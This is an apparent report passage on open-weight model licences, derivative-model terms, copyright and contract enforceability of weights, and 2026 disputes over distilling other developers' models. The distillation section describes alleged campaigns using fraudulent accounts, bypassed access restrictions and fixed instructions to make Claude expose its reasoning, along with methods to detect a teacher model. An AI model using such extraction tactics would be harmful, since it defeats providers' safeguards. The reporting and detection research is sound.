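Meta can also edit the published text of an old licence. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an edit to the Llama 3 licence in August 2026, but the edit changed only web addresses (*Change record*, 2026).

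Neither of Meta's two open-weight releases of 2026 uses the Llama licence. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse model, came out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October under a new Muse Model License. The licence's "limited commercial terms" allow many developers to use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

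According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, developers may train their own variants and distil smaller models, but a business must sign a commercial agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an API if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the past twelve months. This limit would affect far more companies than the old one, and because it looks at the most recent twelve months, a start-up that is exempt at first can become subject to it as it grows.

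### Definitions written for machine learning

Google defined the term that Meta left open. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the earlier models in its open-weight Gemma family, "Model Derivatives" include:

- modifications to Gemma;
- works based on Gemma;
- any other machine-learning model that somebody creates by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or outputs, in order to make that model perform similarly to Gemma.

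The first two items in Gemma's definition of Model Derivatives fairly clearly cover fine-tuning, continued pre-training and merging. The third can also cover a distilled student model, depending on its developer's purpose, although Gemma's outputs are not themselves Model Derivatives.

The wording closely follows CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the 2022 licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) let people use and modify a model but forbid certain uses, and these restrictions also bind all later users. Their terms typically extend to a model "initialized" by a transfer from the original, which describes Case B because continued pre-training starts from the base model's weights. Some also name fine-tuning and quantisation.

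Anyone who distributes Gemma or a Model Derivative must supply a copy of the terms, mark the files they changed, and make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement with recipients. Offering the model as a hosted service counts as distribution. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the firm must delete Gemma and every Model Derivative it controls, whereas Meta's termination clause leaves open whether derivatives must be deleted. Google's clause could therefore require a firm to delete a distilled model that contains none of Gemma's weights. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms, though it is hard to see how it could do this to weights on a firm's own computers.

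Meta requires developers to include "Llama" in a derived model's name, whereas Google, in its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, asks them to leave "gemma" out of the name and mention it afterwards in the repository path or description. Google wants to avoid confusion about which models it made. Meta's rule gives the company publicity and makes a derived model's origin easier to see.

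NVIDIA's Open Model License defines "Derivative Model" and includes a duty to pass on the agreement. Developers who build on NVIDIA's Cosmos models, or train another model on those models' outputs, must also display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos".

### Permissive licences written for software

Apache 2.0 dates from 2004, and its drafters had computer programs in mind. The licence defines a derivative work as one based on the licensed work in which the changes, taken as a whole, are an original work of authorship. The definition excludes works that remain separable from the licensed work or merely link to its interfaces.

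This definition fits model weights badly. Fine-tuning software calculates millions of new values that no person chose, unlike a programmer's edits to a program, so it is doubtful whether those values are a work of authorship. An adapter published without the base weights might fall outside the definition because it remains separable, but could fall within it once somebody permanently merges it into those weights.

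The doubts rarely matter in practice, because the duties are light and apply to copies as well as derivative works. Anyone who distributes either must include the licence, keep the relevant existing notices and mark the changed files. People who modify the model can license their own changes under different terms, including commercial ones, and the licence doesn't list forbidden uses. These duties don't apply to a firm that only sells access to the model and doesn't distribute the weights.

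The MIT licence doesn't define a derivative. Its one condition is that a copyright notice and the licence text accompany all copies or "substantial portions" of the software. Nobody has established whether a model contains a substantial portion of another after training has slightly changed every weight. The *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, listed in SPDX's standard catalogue of licences, instead covers "Model Materials", a term that expressly includes machine-learning models.

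Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under MIT terms, with an added requirement that commercial products above a certain size display the model's name. Small modifiers therefore have almost no paperwork. But if a large company heavily retrains the model before using it, the MIT text provides no test for whether the result still counts as Kimi. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), a Chinese article from September 2026, describes Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax as turning their open-source licences into a way to charge foreign users.

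Other developers have moved towards standard terms. noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0* reports that Google dropped its own terms for the newest Gemma models. Moming, in *Output derivatives clause*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen switched from custom licences to ones the Initiative has approved. DeepSeek now uses MIT-style terms, according to Financial Express. A new licence for a later model doesn't change the terms of earlier ones, so somebody who fine-tunes an earlier Gemma model today still makes a Model Derivative under Google's terms.

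### How terms travel down a chain

Suppose the modifier in Case A publishes its fine-tuned weights, a hobbyist quantises them, a hosting company sells access to the smaller version, and a fourth firm builds an app on that service.

If the base model is Llama 4, the modifier, the hobbyist and the hosting company each owe Meta the same display and naming duties. The licence is non-transferable and does not mention sublicences, so each of them presumably gets its rights directly from Meta. Meta counts any use of the Llama Materials as acceptance, so the terms are supposed to bind the hobbyist even if the modifier never mentioned Llama. Contract law determines whether people can accept terms they have never seen. It is less clear whether the duties apply to the app, because it uses the model but does not obviously contain it.

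Google also requires each distributor to write the use restrictions into its own agreement, so the app developer may have promised both Google and the hosting company to respect them. Leaving the restrictions out would put the hobbyist in breach, but Google can still try to hold later users to the terms, since its definition of Gemma applies "regardless of the source that you obtained it from".

Licence terms can also accumulate as a model is modified. People who modify Llama own their changes and can license them as they wish, and Google lets people who modify Gemma add any conditions that don't conflict with its own. A later user may therefore need permission from the base model's developer and from every earlier modifier. Neither licence sets a point at which a model has changed so much that the original terms stop applying, so a model would still be a Gemma derivative after nine rounds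 of training that each added 30% to its compute.

Neither Meta nor Google has provided for what happens to later users when a company that modified the model and passed it on loses its licence. Later users who hold rights directly from Meta or Google should keep them, but their right to use the modifier's own changes depends on the licence the modifier granted them.

### Merges with conflicting licences

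A merged model is subject to the licence terms of all its parents. Neither Meta nor Google sets a minimum share, so a parent's full licence applies even if it contributes only 5% of a weighted average. Most merging methods need parents with the same architecture, and usually a common ancestor. Conflicts are therefore more likely between terms that different developers have added to the same base model than between, for instance, the Llama and Gemma licences.

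A firm that merges two models can often comply with both licences by displaying both credits and observing both lists of forbidden uses. The stricter terms then govern the whole merged model. For example, SIL International, which publishes language models for indigenous languages, based its licence on OpenRAIL but restricted commercial use. A company that merged one of these models into its own could not freely sell the result, even if the other model's licence allowed it.

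Copyleft terms can make it impossible to comply with every licence that applies to a merged model. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used copyleft software licence, forbids anyone who distributes a derived version from adding restrictions. Google requires anyone who distributes a Gemma derivative to impose Google's use restrictions. A firm that merged a GPL-licensed fine-tune with a Gemma fine-tune could not distribute the result without breaching one of the two licences.

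Similar conflicts may become more common if developers adopt copyleft licences made for AI. A later message in *Output derivatives clause* presents a draft licence, MG-BY-SA, which requires modified models and models distilled from outputs to keep the same licence. The message concedes that the draft does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but argues that it would help developers who want derived models to stay open.

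A firm in this position can ask for permission, replace one of the parent models or keep the merged model to itself. It could also publish a recipe listing the parents and their proportions, so that users can download the parents and merge them themselves. The firm then distributes no weights, though its users still need the right to make and use the merge.

Even Meta's own licences can conflict. Merging a Llama 3 fine-tune into a Llama 3.1 model of the same size may breach the Llama 3 licence, which prohibits using the model to improve any other large language model, except for Llama 3 "or derivative works thereof". The exception covers the merged model if it is a derivative work of Llama 3, but the merge breaches the licence if the result is an improved Llama 3.1. The merged model is plausibly both, so the outcome depends on the meaning of "derivative works", which Meta did not define.

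### Cases A, B and D

In the table, the developer of the invented base model releases it under each licence in turn, and the modifiers publish their weights.

| Case | Llama 4 licence | Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full fine-tuning | Almost certainly covered: copy of the agreement, "Built with Llama", name starting with "Llama" | Model Derivative: copy of the terms, binding use restrictions, notice file, changed files marked | Covered as a derivative work or an altered copy: licence included, notices kept, changed files marked |
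| A, adapter published alone | Unclear whether it is a derivative work; the naming rule probably applies | Probably a work based on Gemma, with the same duties | Possibly outside the definition, because it is separable |
| B, continued pre-training | Same as full fine-tuning | Same as full fine-tuning | Same as full fine-tuning |
| D, merge | Same, plus any terms on either fine-tune | Same, plus any terms on either fine-tune | Same, plus any terms on either fine-tune |

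Case B uses 6,000 times as many training tokens as Case A, which makes its modifier a provider under the EU's criterion, but the licence obligations are the same in both cases. If the modifiers sold access instead of publishing weights, they would not have to pass on the Apache licence, but most of the Gemma duties and Llama's display and naming rules would still apply.

### What surveys of repositories found

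The drift towards permissive licences continues when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

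*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets through models to applications. Permissive licences were preserved along the whole chain 95.1% of the time, but each category of licence that carried obligations was preserved less than 7% of the time. Licences written for machine learning, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, were preserved in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

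These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. An application's licence label may describe only the developer's own code, and Meta does not require products that contain Llama to adopt the Llama licence. A developer can label its code MIT, supply Meta's agreement with the weights and comply fully. The label still misleads anyone who relies on it to learn what they may do with the whole product.

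Even the simplest licence duties often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 AI artifacts that prominent organisations on Hugging Face had labelled with a permissive licence. Only 7 (1.5%) came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 included the licence text. Some of these organisations are the original developers and don't need a licence to their own work. But people who modify that work cannot keep a copyright notice that was never there, and may be unsure which version of the terms the developer meant.

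Software could catch many of these problems. Jewitt and colleagues encoded almost 200 licence clauses in a prototype that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. *Don't Trust the Label* proposes that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licences of a project's sources next to its own and warn users when they conflict. Both ideas depend on developers declaring the base models and datasets they used, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in the site's metadata.

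## Whether copyright and contract make the licence terms enforceable

A derivative clause can rest on copyright, which binds everyone, or on contract, which binds only people who accepted the licence. If Meta owns copyright in Llama's weights, nobody may copy or adapt them without its permission, and the licence sets the conditions of that permission.

Open-source software licences rest mainly on copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of one such licence were enforceable copyright conditions. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that US courts distinguish these conditions from other promises in a licence. Only breaking a condition supports a copyright claim, so even if Meta held copyright in its weights, it might have to sue for breach of contract over some of its terms.

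If copyright does not protect weights, developers that restrict how people use their models have the most to lose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, and 3.4% were Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

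### Copyright in weights

US copyright protects only what a human author created. A developer chooses the training data and method, but the training software sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley consider a developer's control over individual weights at least as remote. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, also attributes weights to training rather than human authorship. The law firm HWL Ebsworth similarly concludes that in Australia even skilful selection of training data may not count as authorship, because it does not directly shape the model's final form.

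Weights are also functional. US copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and a weight matters only for its effect on a calculation. In the EU, a work is not original if its technical function dictates its expression. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog article, treats functionality as a harder obstacle to copyright than the lack of a human author.

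The best argument for copyright in model weights compares them with compiled software. US courts protect compiled programs even though people cannot read the ones and zeros, and anyone who downloads a model copies the whole file rather than one functional feature. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights are not translated from human-written text.

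A developer could also base a copyright claim on its creative choices, such as which texts to include and which answers to reward. US law can protect a person's creative selection or arrangement even of machine-generated material, according to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg (2026). But most large training sets come from automated collection and filtering, so a modifier that picked 10,000 examples by hand may have a better claim to its dataset than the original developer has to its 15 trillion tokens. Copyright in either dataset would not necessarily extend to the weights trained on it.

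Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could write some text, train its model to memorise it, and argue that anyone who copies the model copies the text too. They doubt that an AI company would make this argument in court, because authors make the same one when they sue AI companies. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

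The case against copyright in AI models seems stronger than the case for it, at least in the United States, though no court has settled the question. In March 2023, Meta acted as if it held copyright in the first Llama model, sending takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. It eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

### The EU database right

The EU has a separate database right, which does not require creativity. It protects a collection of independent items that people can access individually, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The right lasts 15 years, and substantial new investment can start a new term.

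Wolters Kluwer's article argues that a file of weights could qualify as a database. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and has held that items can have independent value if they are useful to interested third parties. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, but developers clearly value the collection.

The investment requirement is a bigger obstacle. In *BHB v William Hill*, a case about horse-racing data, the Court of Justice counted only money spent on finding and collecting existing material, not money spent on creating the contents of a database. The article argues that training organises information already in the training data. This reading is strained, because the values of the weights did not exist until the training software calculated them.

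If the right did apply, it would help enforce derivative clauses against people who never accepted them. According to the article, somebody else's fine-tune could count as a derivative database, and the original maker could object if the fine-tune still used a substantial part of the original. But only makers based in the EU have the right. The French company Mistral could try to claim it, while Meta, Google and Moonshot AI probably could not.

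### Derivative works and adaptations

Even if copyright protects weights, the owner must show that the protection extends to the altered version. Henderson and Lemley explain that a model would have to be "substantially similar" to the original to be a derivative work under US law. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that some courts test similarity partly by an ordinary observer's reaction. An ordinary observer could not judge whether two models are similar by looking at two files of 70 billion numbers.

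Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight in a model slightly, for example from 0.0213 to 0.0214. Few numbers in the original and fine-tuned files may then match exactly, even though the models answer most questions alike. Counting identical numbers would therefore fail to detect the copying. An expert could show the similarity by comparing the models' answers, but those reflect function, which copyright does not protect. The expert could instead compare the overall pattern of the weights, but the court would still have to decide whether that pattern is expression or function.

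EU law has no general right of adaptation, but its directive on computer programs gives the owner control over the translation, adaptation, arrangement and "any other alteration" of a program. UK law similarly treats an altered version of a program as an adaptation. These definitions suit fine-tuning better than the American one, but they apply only if weights are a computer program. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, this is doubtful because weights are numerical values rather than code. If a UK court treated weights as an ordinary literary work, adaptation would be much narrower, covering things like translations and stage versions. The owner would then have to show that the fine-tune reproduces a substantial part of the original.

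*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) makes the clearest argument for treating a fine-tune as a derivative work. It interprets a model as a compressed copy or derivative work of its training data, and a fine-tune as a new derivative work of both the base model and the added data. This interpretation gives fine-tunes a consistent place in copyright law, but it also implies that much of the protected content in a model belongs to the training data's authors rather than to the developer.

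The doctrine matters less for the modifier in Case A than for people who receive its model. The modifier starts by copying the base weights, and the modifier needs permission for that first copy if copyright protects those weights. A hobbyist who downloads just the fine-tuned version needs the base developer's permission only if that version still contains enough of the original.

### People who never accepted the licence

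If neither copyright nor the database right applies, the developer has to rely on contract. Most US courts will enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. A modifier that clicked to accept the Llama licence before downloading the weights is unlikely to persuade a court that it never agreed.

Some people re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing. A hobbyist who downloads one of these copies has made no promise to Meta. Meta's licence treats use as acceptance, but it is hard to show that someone accepted terms they had never seen. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data. The company could reach that data without logging in or having an account subject to Meta's terms.

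Google requires distributors to pass on its use restrictions, but this stops helping once a distributor leaves them out. Google could sue that distributor, but might struggle to prove a financial loss. It would have no contract with people who later received the model without seeing the terms. Copyleft licences have the same weakness if they cannot rely on copyright.

### When US copyright law overrides a contract

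A contract claim may fail even against somebody who clicked "accept", because the US Copyright Act pre-empts (overrides) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. US appeals courts disagree about how far this affects contracts.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software licence that came in the product's packaging, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode its contract claim because the claim was an attempt to control copying. Several courts apply the same rule to material that copyright does not protect. A developer could therefore lose its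 copyright claim because copyright does not protect the weights, and then lose its contract claim because it seeks the same control over copying.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal district judge in California objected to a company creating a private copyright system through standard terms for hundreds of millions of users. He distinguished those terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies.

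Henderson and Lemley think federal copyright law may pre-empt naming rules, bans on commercial use and limits on modification, because all of these concern copying, display or derivative products. Bans on dangerous uses may be less vulnerable. A promise to pay also makes pre-emption less likely, which strengthens the commercial agreements that Meta requires from larger businesses selling access to Muse Spark Open. Californian law governs the Llama 4 licence, and the position of the federal appeals court that covers California is unclear.

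If a developer does own copyright in its model, licence terms that restrict competition could be challenged as copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a US appeals court found that a software company had misused its copyright by banning a licensee from developing competing software for 99 years. The Llama 3 licence's ban on using the model to improve other language models could face the same objection.

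### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract. In the US and the EU, someone who acquires a secret can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that another person had disclosed it unlawfully. But the information must still be secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

Weights that anyone can download do not meet these conditions. Asking users to accept a licence first makes little difference if almost anyone can do so. After a leak, a developer may be able to act against the people responsible and the first recipients, but the secret is lost once the weights have spread widely.

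Trade-secret law can still protect what a developer did not publish, such as its training data, methods and unreleased models. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can also treat the new weights as a trade secret, even from the base model's developer, if it keeps them on its own servers. The firm cannot use trade-secret law to stop people from studying the base weights, because the law allows reverse engineering.

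### What courts have said about works inside models

Two European rulings from November 2025 address whether a model contains a copy of a copyright work. Both concern works that developers used as training data, not models copied from other models.

In England, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training after evidence at trial indicated that the training took place on servers outside the UK, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. It continued to argue that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. According to the law firm William Fry, Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs, only that making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK.

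The judge rejected this. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she found that training on the photographs altered the model's weights, but that the finished model did not store the photographs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, she also found that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them.

In December 2025, the same judge allowed Getty to appeal in a follow-up judgment, the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She described the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model as a new and important question on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

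GEMA, the German music-rights society, had more success against OpenAI in Munich. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them without deceptive prompts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court treated both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. It did not matter that the memorised lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, CMS explains. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to the law firm MME (2026).

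The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the English judge did not face a claim that the model stored particular photographs, whereas the German case involved lyrics that the models could reproduce. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach and find that a copy exists only where people can easily extract the work.

No US court had decided that question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Two courts had rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted material. In its 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office takes the view that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper object that the report cites no case in support. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes, which could influence his view of authors' claims, but his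 doubts about copyright in weights go against the interests of companies that license their models.

Even if GEMA wins on appeal, OpenAI will not gain copyright in its own weights, because the rights in the lyrics belong to songwriters and publishers. But the ruling could create a risk for modifiers, because downloading a base model that contains a copy of a song may make another copy. The modifier in Case A could follow every term of the base model's licence and still infringe a songwriter's copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applied.

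If a court recognised copyright in weights, the Munich reasoning would help the owner argue that spreading a work across altered numbers does not remove it. The English reasoning could help the developer of a distilled student, which learns patterns from its teacher without taking the teacher's weights. It would help the modifier in Case A much less, because the modifier starts by copying the entire file. The finding on importation could also let an owner act in the UK against a derived model made abroad.

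### No known ruling on an open-weight licence

As of December 2026, no court appears to have enforced an open-weight model licence. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear breaches. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion to make intimate images of others without their consent, which its licence prohibits. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but the developers of those models did not sue.

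The lack of rulings does not show that the licences are unenforceable. Lawsuits are expensive, and many breaches consist only of leaving out a required notice or name. A developer that sues also risks a ruling that nobody owns the weights, which would weaken the developer's position against everyone else who uses them.

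## Models trained on another model's outputs

In Case C, a firm trains an 8-billion-parameter student from random weights on 3 trillion tokens generated by the base model. The student contains none of the base model's weights, but much of what it can do comes from that model. Depending on which rule applies, the firm may have no obligations to the base model's developer, may have to put the developer's brand in the student's name, or may have had no right to train the student.

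### How the rules apply to Case C

If the firm sells the student in the EU, it is probably a provider under the EU AI Act, but only because it trained its own model. The one-third criterion doesn't apply, because it covers modifications and the firm in Case C didn't modify an existing model. The student generates text and took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just above the level at which the European Commission generally treats such a model as general-purpose. As a provider, the firm has to document the whole model. The modifier in Case B has to document only its changes, although it used more than 17 times as much training compute.

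The European Commission's cumulative measure counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Under this measure, Case C comes to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5.6% of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The total would be the same if the teacher were a systemic-risk model of the same size. A firm that continued training that teacher's weights would add all of the teacher's training compute to its total, but the student in Case C would need about 53 trillion tokens of outputs to reach the threshold.

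If the firm published its 3 trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would no longer count either. The Commission reasons that public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable" from other public data. A firm that distils a closed model has to estimate the compute used to generate the teacher's answers without knowing the teacher's size.

Case C is far too small to fall under the American state laws. Those laws count the original training run and later changes to an earlier model, so even a larger student's total would not obviously include its teacher's training.

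Google's older Gemma terms go furthest of the licences, because they can make the student a Model Derivative if the firm meant it to perform similarly to Gemma. A firm could argue that a student with a ninth of the teacher's parameters would never perform similarly, but training it to copy the teacher's answers over 3 trillion tokens makes that hard to believe. The Llama 4 licence applies whatever the firm's purpose and requires only that the student carry the Llama name. A student trained on outputs alone is neither a copy nor a derivative work on any ordinary reading, so the MIT and Apache licences probably attach no conditions to it.

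Most leading developers of closed models, including Anthropic, explicitly ban distillation, according to Liu's CNN article *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. These bans are contract terms and have the same weaknesses as the contract claims over weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. These buyers may never have accepted the terms.

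| Rule | Does it cover the student in Case C? | Consequence for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a model of the firm's own | A provider's duties for the whole student |
| American state laws | No, too little compute | None |
| Gemma terms | Yes, if the firm meant it to perform similarly to Gemma | Must pass on the terms and use restrictions |
| Llama 4 licence | Yes, if the firm releases it | Name must start with "Llama" |
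| Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences | Yes, unless it counts as a derivative work | Training it breaches the licence |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Probably not | None |
| Typical terms for a closed model | Yes, if the firm accepted them | Training it breaches the contract |

### The disputes of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to the US House Select Committee on China, OpenAI said that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Liu, who quotes the memo.

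Later that month, Anthropic similarly alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to InfoCom's Greek news article *Η Anthropic κατηγορεί κινεζικά εργαστήρια για κλοπή δεδομένων* (2026).

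Anthropic's figures were much higher by September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company accused seven Chinese developers of secretly using Claude in a new report, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic alleges that operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Alibaba then fine-tuned its Qwen models on the results.

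If that happened, it differs from Case C. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, a tenth of the student's training data in Case C. That is a lot for fine-tuning but little for training a large model from scratch. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a developer that fine-tunes its own model on someone else's outputs doesn't create a new model.

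The US government sided with the developers. In July, after speculation that Moonshot AI had used American companies' intellectual property to train Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused six firms of running these campaigns and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

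The three agencies' advisory is not precise enough to prove which model was trained on which other model's outputs. It lists GPT-5 among the teacher models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures, Tom's Hardware reports. On 27 July, its commerce ministry alleged in turn that "many" American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). As a possible example, Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Even if this is true, it may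 have been allowed. Kimi K2's MIT-style terms do not restrict training on the model's outputs, and they may also apply to K2.5.

By mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Developers have relied more on their own defences. The Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic cites early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent reduction in harvested data. Zhou writes that Anthropic's measures include preventing users from editing the conversation history in ways that expose Claude's reasoning, and separating older models more strictly from newer ones.

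### What account logs can show

Anthropic bases its allegations on its own records. It identified the campaigns from linked IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure that did not look like normal customer traffic, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. InfoCom adds that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff, and that MiniMax moved half its traffic to a new Claude model soon after Anthropic released it.

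Logs like these can be good evidence of who collected outputs and how many, but they don't record what happened to the outputs afterwards. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the three developers' gains were substantial, but that the company could not quantify them precisely. The traffic could also have had a purpose other than training. In the September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot AI could have saved those answers for training, but the requests alone would not show whether it did.

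The accuser also holds the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account unless a court orders disclosure. If a developer bought other people's conversations with the teacher model, the logs show only ordinary customer use, and an investigator has to look for traces of the teacher's outputs in the student model.

### Identifying a teacher from its student

Style is the most obvious trace a teacher model leaves in a student trained on its outputs. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five larger teacher models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the wording of students and teachers was barely better than guessing. Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to a student's text was also unreliable, and one teacher assigned especially low probability to its own student's summaries.

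Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb. It identified the right teacher about 50 to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. That is still a poor basis for an accusation, since the classifier would be wrong in at least three cases out of ten. It also always picks one of the five teachers, even if the student learned from none of them.

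Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

score = L(earlier version) − L(suspect)

where L measures how surprising a model finds the teacher's text (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token). Suppose one teacher's text scores 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.95 under the suspect, while another's scores 1.10 and 1.02. The differences are 0.25 and 0.08, so the suspect has moved more towards the first teacher. Without the earlier version, the test would mostly pick up which teacher writes the most predictable text.

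Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 student models themselves, and the method identified the true teacher from four candidates almost every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from R1. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Developers of many closed models hide the models' full reasoning, so the method works worst on models from some of the developers who complain most about distillation.

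Choosing the best-matching teacher from a list is also easier than deciding whether distillation happened at all. To decide whether it happened, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to beat the second by a minimum margin, which they set using models whose teachers they knew. They then checked for false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list.

| How the researchers set the margin | Correct decisions | False alarms with the true teacher removed |
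|---|---|---|
| Using other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (83%) | 0 of 19 |
| Using students of other teachers only | 46 of 76 (61%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Even the 0 of 19 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test with a true false-positive rate of 14% would produce no false alarms in 19 independent trials about one time in 18. The second row is closer to a real dispute over a new closed model, because an investigator may have no confirmed students of that model to calibrate the test on. The test also missed six of the seven students of a Llama model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

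The test also has practical limits. The tester needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to text that somebody else wrote. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but not for a model whose API returns only text. A suitable earlier version may not exist. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide the signal. When the researchers had Llama answer in a special format, the test identified the teacher for only half of the students, or three-quarters after they adjusted it.

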